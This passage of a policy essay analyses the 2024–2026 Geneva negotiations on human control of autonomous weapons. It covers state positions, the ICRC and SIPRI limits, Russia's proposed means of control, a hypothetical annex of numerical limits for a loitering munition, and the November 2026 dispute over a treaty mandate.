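The weapons a state has do not alone determine its position. Australia, France and Germany all have sensor-fuzed shells, and all told the May 2025 meeting that the law does not always require direct control. That view suits an army with these shells, because its gunners cannot control them after firing. But Brazil said the same, and Jenzen-Jones does not list it among the shells' owners. Australia opposed a standard of human control in 2024 and accepted the compromise wording a year later, and a change in its weapons is unlikely to explain the shift. A better test would track many states over time to see whether they came to prefer narrower definitions after buying weapons that a wider one would cover.

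Even if states' preferred definitions matched their interests perfectly, that would not refute their arguments, which can be checked whatever the motive behind them. Germany's interest in its artillery shells does not show that self-destruction mechanisms fail to protect civilians, and the United States' interest in mines does not show that mines need a second set of rules. Russia's wish to keep its weapons free of limits does not make the term "meaningful" any more precise.

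A government's motives matter much more when others cannot check what it says. Anyone can examine Russia's claim that nobody can find universal criteria for control. But if a government says its operators checked a target carefully and then keeps the records secret, outsiders have to take its word, and its interest in the answer is a good reason to doubt the claim.

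## Replacing the adjective with a list of measures

Supporters of a treaty usually answer the charge of subjectivity by keeping human control as a heading and listing specific measures under it as the obligations. Similarly, a fire code may start by requiring every building to be safe, but the builder's real duties concern the number of exits, the width of the stairs and the testing of the alarms. With such a list for autonomous weapons, governments could argue about flight times and search areas, and less often about whether control was "meaningful".

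### From qualities to limits

Article 36's *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) sorted the requirement under the same four headings that Roff and Moyes gave to delegates. Under the heading on information, for example, a commander should know what result the attack is meant to achieve, how the weapon recognises a target, and what else is in the area. Most of the headings introduce new adjectives, such as "predictable", "reliable", "accurate" and "timely", so the list divides one large judgement into several smaller ones. That is still progress, because a tester can count how often a weapon misreads a radar signal.

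Vincent Boulanin and colleagues turned from desirable qualities to practical limits in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a joint report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They grouped the measures by what each one acts on:

- **The weapon.** Users can limit the types of target, the time and area of the search, and the force of the warhead. They can also require a fail-safe, such as self-destruction.
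- **The environment.** Users can choose an area without civilians, or keep civilians out with warnings, barriers and exclusion zones.
- **The human–machine relation.** Designers can make it possible for somebody to supervise the weapon and intervene.

One group of measures can partly make up for another. For example, a munition may need less supervision over an empty stretch of sea, where there is little it could hit by mistake.

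In May 2021 the ICRC recommended new rules along these lines. It proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to attack people. For all others, it proposed limits on the targets, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations of use, together with effective supervision that allows timely intervention. A tank would be a permitted target because it is military by nature, but a bridge that becomes a military objective only because an army is crossing it would not.

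The proposed ban on attacking people needs no measure of control, because a reviewer can check whether a target profile describes a person or a radar. An attack on a radar may still kill its crew, so the ban would not satisfy everyone concerned about dignity. The ban on unpredictable weapons, however, depends on the word "sufficiently", which raises the same difficulty as "meaningful".

Jonathan Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) organised the proposals in the literature around the person who decides to use the weapon. Its five elements are awareness, weaponeering (a military term for matching a weapon and its settings to a target), context control, prediction and accountability. A commander would learn how the weapon behaves and what the area contains, choose the settings, restrict the time and place, predict the result, and answer for it afterwards.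 If the predicted result is unacceptable, the commander can tighten the settings or call off the launch.

Kwik's scheme is useful because it gives the measures an order and a purpose. Limits on area and time matter because they make a prediction possible. But at the end of the process, the commander still has to judge whether the prediction is good enough.

### The rolling text of December 2025

The drafts in Geneva moved in the same direction over several years. The Chair's July 2024 draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement". Its description of autonomous weapons also covered systems needing "only nominal human input after activation", which Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) welcomed as a protection against loopholes. According to Digital Watch, a November 2024 version prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without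 context-appropriate human control and judgement.

Neither provision is in the GGE on LAWS text of 18 December 2025, which describes only weapons that can find and attack targets without an operator's intervention. A person who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on might count as intervening, and the text would then not cover the weapon. The 2024 wording on nominal input had dealt with this case.

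The December text prohibits using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, or that nobody could use in compliance with IHL. It also prohibits using any autonomous weapon when its users cannot anticipate and limit the effects of an attack "as required by IHL". These prohibitions mostly restate existing law. The one on effects comes closest to a ban on weapons without human control, but it doesn't mention control.

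Human control appears as a requirement instead. Context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed to ensure" that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law. States "should" ensure it through a list of measures:

- They keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations and giving due regard to ethical considerations.
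- They make sure that users can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements.
- They prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during the mission.
- They make sure that somebody can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner, or that it can destroy or disable itself.
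- They confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the text set out positive obligations without making clear that a lack of control should lead to a prohibition. It did not insist on the word "meaningful" and considered the substance more important. It also wanted to restore a deleted requirement that effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible.

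The list replaced one contested adjective with several words that still leave room for argument, though about narrower matters, including "adequately", "significantly" and "timely". For example, two engineers can test whether a weapon changed its search area during a flight, and then disagree only about whether the change was significant. Acheson reports that participants in a January 2026 consultation were worried about "significantly" in particular.

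The text also mixes recommendations with requirements. States "should" adopt the measures of control, but "must" take them into account in the design, development and use of the weapons. Legal reviews, testing, training and steps against automation bias were measures that states "should" take "in addition to their legal obligations". *Box IV* (Stop Killer Robots, March 2026) asked the group to delete that phrase so that these measures could themselves become legal requirements.

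### What changed by September 2026

The Chair issued a further rolling text on 5 June 2026 and a draft of the group's final report on 7 July, according to UNODA's document list. At the last session, Norway's delegation preferred the draft report's wording to the Chair's newer suggestions because the draft made clear that human judgement and control did not necessarily mean constant direct control. This clarification dealt with one of the main objections to the term, but the argument continued.

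According to a United Nations transcript of the debate, the Chair suggested changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel and Britain supported this. Pakistan objected that readers might think a machine could control itself if the phrase expressly described only the judgment as human. Norway was sceptical because it already considered the original wording a major concession, but it was willing to accept the new order if the surrounding paragraphs kept the substance.

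The more important dispute was about the next sentence, which allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine", based on an attack's anticipated effects, that the use would comply with the law. Pakistan warned that a state could meet this requirement by making the determination in good faith before launch, however little ability it had to restrain the weapon afterwards. This is close to Moyes's fear that one assessment might cover a whole week of attacks. Israel, by contrast, objected that the wording might require a person to make a determination for each use, which it did not think the law demanded.

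Ireland proposed that people should also remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible for an air-defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds. Norway understood the proposal to mean that whenever the law requires a judgement, a person must be able to apply the result to the weapon, which would not require constant control. On that reading, the crew of a Phalanx could make the judgement before switching the gun on. But Norway pointed out that the duty of constant care may require a new assessment when circumstances change, so the crew would need to be able to switch the gun off if an airliner approached.

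Delegations then disagreed about whether the measures were requirements, as the ICRC maintained. Israel saw them as examples of practical tools and wanted the list to open with the phrase "can include, where appropriate". This would have reintroduced the word "appropriate", which the list was meant to make unnecessary. Norway praised the Chair's opening line because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Pakistan wanted them to be mandatory but was prepared to accept the same ambiguity: "If we cannot make it mandatory, let's not make it optional either."

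The wording of individual measures changed too. The Chair had removed the reference to the number of engagements, arguing that "scale" already included it, and Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked for it back. Norway accepted the Chair's point but thought a limit on the number of strikes before somebody had to renew the authorisation gave more practical guidance. Norway had the better argument, because an investigator can count strikes, which isn't possible with "scale".

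In explaining other revisions, the Chair said he had removed "adequate" because it was ambiguous, according to another United Nations transcript. The same paragraph of the draft would require a weapon's effects, as well as its operation, to be predictable. Predictability, explainability and traceability had thus returned to the draft. One delegation welcomed this in a United Nations transcript and saw the three as a foundation for meaningful human control.

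The final report does not mention any of the three, or the design and development of weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Removing "adequate" made a requirement less vague, but the requirement expressed by "predictable" was lost when that word was cut.

Human Rights Watch writes that the text's legal scope also narrowed, from international law in general in the December version to IHL alone in the final one. The Chair described the agreed standard a little more broadly, as compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". The difference could matter because Norway understood that phrase to include human rights law as far as it applies in war.

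The measure on legal reviews may have become stronger. In December, the text said that states "should" carry them out. The Turkish delegate listed paragraphs worded as "must" shortly before the adoption, including the one on legal reviews, according to the United Nations transcript. The list, which was not meant to be complete, did not include the paragraph on measures of control. Turkey added that each state would conduct reviews according to its own existing obligations. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, the treaty that requires such reviews.

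### Russia's eight means of control

Russia rejects a common standard of human control, but its own submissions list eight ways to exercise it. The table shows them alongside the measures in the December 2025 text.

| Russia's means of control | Closest measure in the December text | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| More reliable and fault-tolerant systems | Testing and evaluation | The text does not mention reliability |
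| Limits on the types of target | The same limits, plus confinement to military objects | The text is stricter |
| Limits on duration, area and scale | The same limits, plus the number of engagements | The text is more specific |
| Prompt intervention and deactivation | Timely deactivation, or a self-destruct or similar mechanism | The text accepts a mechanism in place of intervention |
| Testing in realistic operating conditions | Testing, including realistic simulations | Very little |
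| Only trained personnel may operate the weapon | Guidance and training for operators and commanders | Russia bars untrained operators outright |
| Control over manufacture | No manufacture of weapons that nobody could use lawfully | Russia means control of the production process |
| Control over dismantling and disposal | Destruction of unlawful weapons kept for training, once no longer needed | The text covers only those weapons |

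Six of the eight measures have a fairly close counterpart in Russia's recommendations, which are more demanding in a few places. For example, Russia asks for prompt intervention, while a munition that destroys itself after an hour satisfies the December measure on deactivation even if nobody can recall it. Because Russia itself recommends limits on targets, time and area, it is hard to maintain that they are too subjective for an international text.

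The lists differ more in their requirements for people. Apart from training, Russia's means concern the machine, its manufacture, and the limits of its mission. The December text also calls for a person to assess the legal obligations, for interfaces that operators can understand, and for states to counter automation bias. Russia has accepted elsewhere that the responsible official needs to know how the system works, but this is not one of its eight means. An operator who approved every strike without reading the details could satisfy the Russian list if the weapon was reliable and the operator had completed the training.

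Russia's position and the December text differ little on paper over whether the measures are obligatory, though this is supposed to be their greatest difference. Russia leaves the choice of measures to each state, and the December text only recommends them. Even without legal force, a common list gives other governments a set of questions to ask a state about its weapons. A state that uses no time limit, for example, would have to explain why. If a later treaty changed "should" to "must", that state would also be breaking the law. Russia accepts the measures but has not agreed to make them binding.

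### Limits for one loitering munition

A list of headings restricts little on its own. The December text calls for limits on duration and area, but a state could set them at a month and the whole of an enemy's territory. The ICRC acknowledged in September that the measures set no maximum for either. A hypothetical treaty annex with invented figures can show how far numbers would help. It would cover a munition like the Harpy, used against air-defence radars on ships and small islands near an enemy coast.

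| Limit | How an investigator could check it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Only radar types on a list fixed before launch | Compare the weapon's target file with the list | Whether a civilian radar gives a similar signal |
| A search area of 20 by 10 kilometres | Compare the settings with the place of impact | Nothing important |
| A search of 40 minutes, after which the munition ditches in the sea | Compare the times of launch and impact | Nothing important |
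| No more than four munitions per authorisation | Count the launches | Nothing important |
| No civilian vessel in the area, or within 25 kilometres of it, at launch | Examine the stored surveillance picture | Whether the picture would show a small boat |
| The operator can abort the attack, and the munition ditches if it loses contact for one minute | Test the weapon and inspect the log | Whether the operator was paying attention |
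| The operator has passed a test on this model within the past year | Inspect the training record | Whether the operator understood the weapon |
| The commander adds any further limits "appropriate" in the circumstances | Review the commander's reasons | Nearly everything |

Most of these checks would require access to the state's records. With that access, investigators from rival countries should almost always agree about the first four limits. They would also agree about what the surveillance picture showed, unless it was poor.

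The 25 kilometres come from a calculation. A civilian boat travelling at 20 knots, or 37 kilometres an hour, covers about 25 kilometres in 40 minutes. If there is no boat within that distance of the search area at launch, none travelling at that speed can enter it before the search ends. The distance has to grow if the picture is old:

clear distance = assumed boat speed × (search time + age of the picture)

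If the picture was taken an hour before launch, the boats have 100 minutes to move, and the clear distance rises to about 62 kilometres. If the picture is new and the search lasts only 20 minutes, the distance falls to about 12 kilometres. The commander can choose between a shorter search, a newer picture and a wider empty area. A formula like this adjusts to the context without relying on personal judgement, so at least part of "context-appropriate" can become a rule. States would still have to choose the assumed speed, since some boats are faster than 20 knots, but they can do so in advance.

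The list still cannot cover everything. If the enemy parks a mobile radar beside a fisherman's house on one of the islands, the launch may comply with every numerical limit, because the annex covers civilian vessels but not houses. The drafters could add houses, but the list would still omit other cases, such as a lighthouse or a camp of seabird researchers. The last row of the table is meant for such cases, and it brings back the disagreement about what is enough.

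The word "appropriate" returns in the last row, but it causes fewer problems there than it would in a treaty with no other conditions. A government that sent its munition out for six hours could not defend itself by calling the flight appropriate, because the residual duty can add limits but cannot relax the numbers. Disputes over the word would be confined to launches that met all the other conditions. However, the annex would have to treat the numbers as minimum requirements. If a commander could replace them with other "appropriate" measures, as Israel's wording for the Geneva list suggests, every row would be open to the same dispute.

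Fixed numbers have drawbacks too. A navy under attack might have good reason to search for 50 minutes on an empty ocean, and the annex would forbid it. An air-defence gun would need a different annex, and a drone that hunts tanks would need another. States may sensibly prefer to put general headings in the treaty and figures in an annex that they can revise more easily, but the headings would then have little effect until the annex existed.

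### What blocked the treaty in November 2026

Before the review conference, the parties had yet to decide whether to turn the September elements into treaty law. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. JURIST describes the November count of 98 as including states that were only "open to" negotiating a binding instrument.

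Even more states supported a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee on 29 October. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports 163 votes in favour, nine abstentions and five votes against, from Russia, the United States, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. However, the resolution called on the CCW to advance to negotiations on "an instrument" and did not expressly say that it should be binding. Some of the 163 may have voted for it because it left that open.

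Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on these weapons, had proposed a mandate on 23 October for 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. A protocol would bind the states that joined it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to go faster, with 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027.

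The conference began badly when Russia blocked the agenda on Monday, according to Løvold. By Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposed mandate were in square brackets, which mark text that has not been agreed. "Consider and formulate" was an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" was an alternative to "protocol". Another sentence suggested that the result would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

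On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone could explain. Overnight, the majority offered an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and a presumption in favour of a protocol, then dropped that presumption too. Russia still refused, and the final wording was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding.

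Løvold works for Lex International, an organisation that campaigns for such law, and his account of the closed meetings relies partly on what delegates told him. But Russia had publicly taken the same position two months earlier. According to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting, it asked for the expert group to "remain a forum for discussions" and saw no convincing arguments for "additional restrictions or prohibitions". The words it reportedly struck out in November, "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", closely match those objections. The second phrase is not radical in this forum, since the CCW's full title includes "prohibitions or restrictions".

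The United States took a similar position, favouring voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions, according to JURIST. Turkey had also said on record in September that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument, although it was ready to accept the elements.

Legal form was the main obstacle to the treaty mandate. The consensus rule allowed a handful of states to overrule the majority, and Russia's delegation reportedly also told others that it had no instructions to agree to negotiations. The conference eventually adopted a mandate despite the dispute over the agenda. Russia and the United States had both accepted a text in September that required human control, so the meaning of the term was not the immediate obstacle.

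The dispute over legal form overlapped with the one over control. A protocol that only codified existing law would probably treat human control as a means of obeying that law, as Israel and others do, while one that added new rules could make human control a duty in its own right, with binding measures. Governments can accept the words "control and human judgement" much more easily in a non-binding document.

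The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result a significant step forward. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes its statement that the parties had agreed to begin drafting an instrument "aimed at regulating the use" of these weapons. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules and continued to call for "meaningful human control". Both descriptions are accurate, because the group now has to draft an instrument rather than only elements of one, as under its previous mandate, but no state has promised to be bound by the result.

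The requirement of human control remained after the September session, but without the words "meaningful" and "context-appropriate" and without several of the measures that would have specified what it meant. The group had recommended its elements to the conference "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so delegations can reopen any of them in 2027, including the order of "control" and "judgement".
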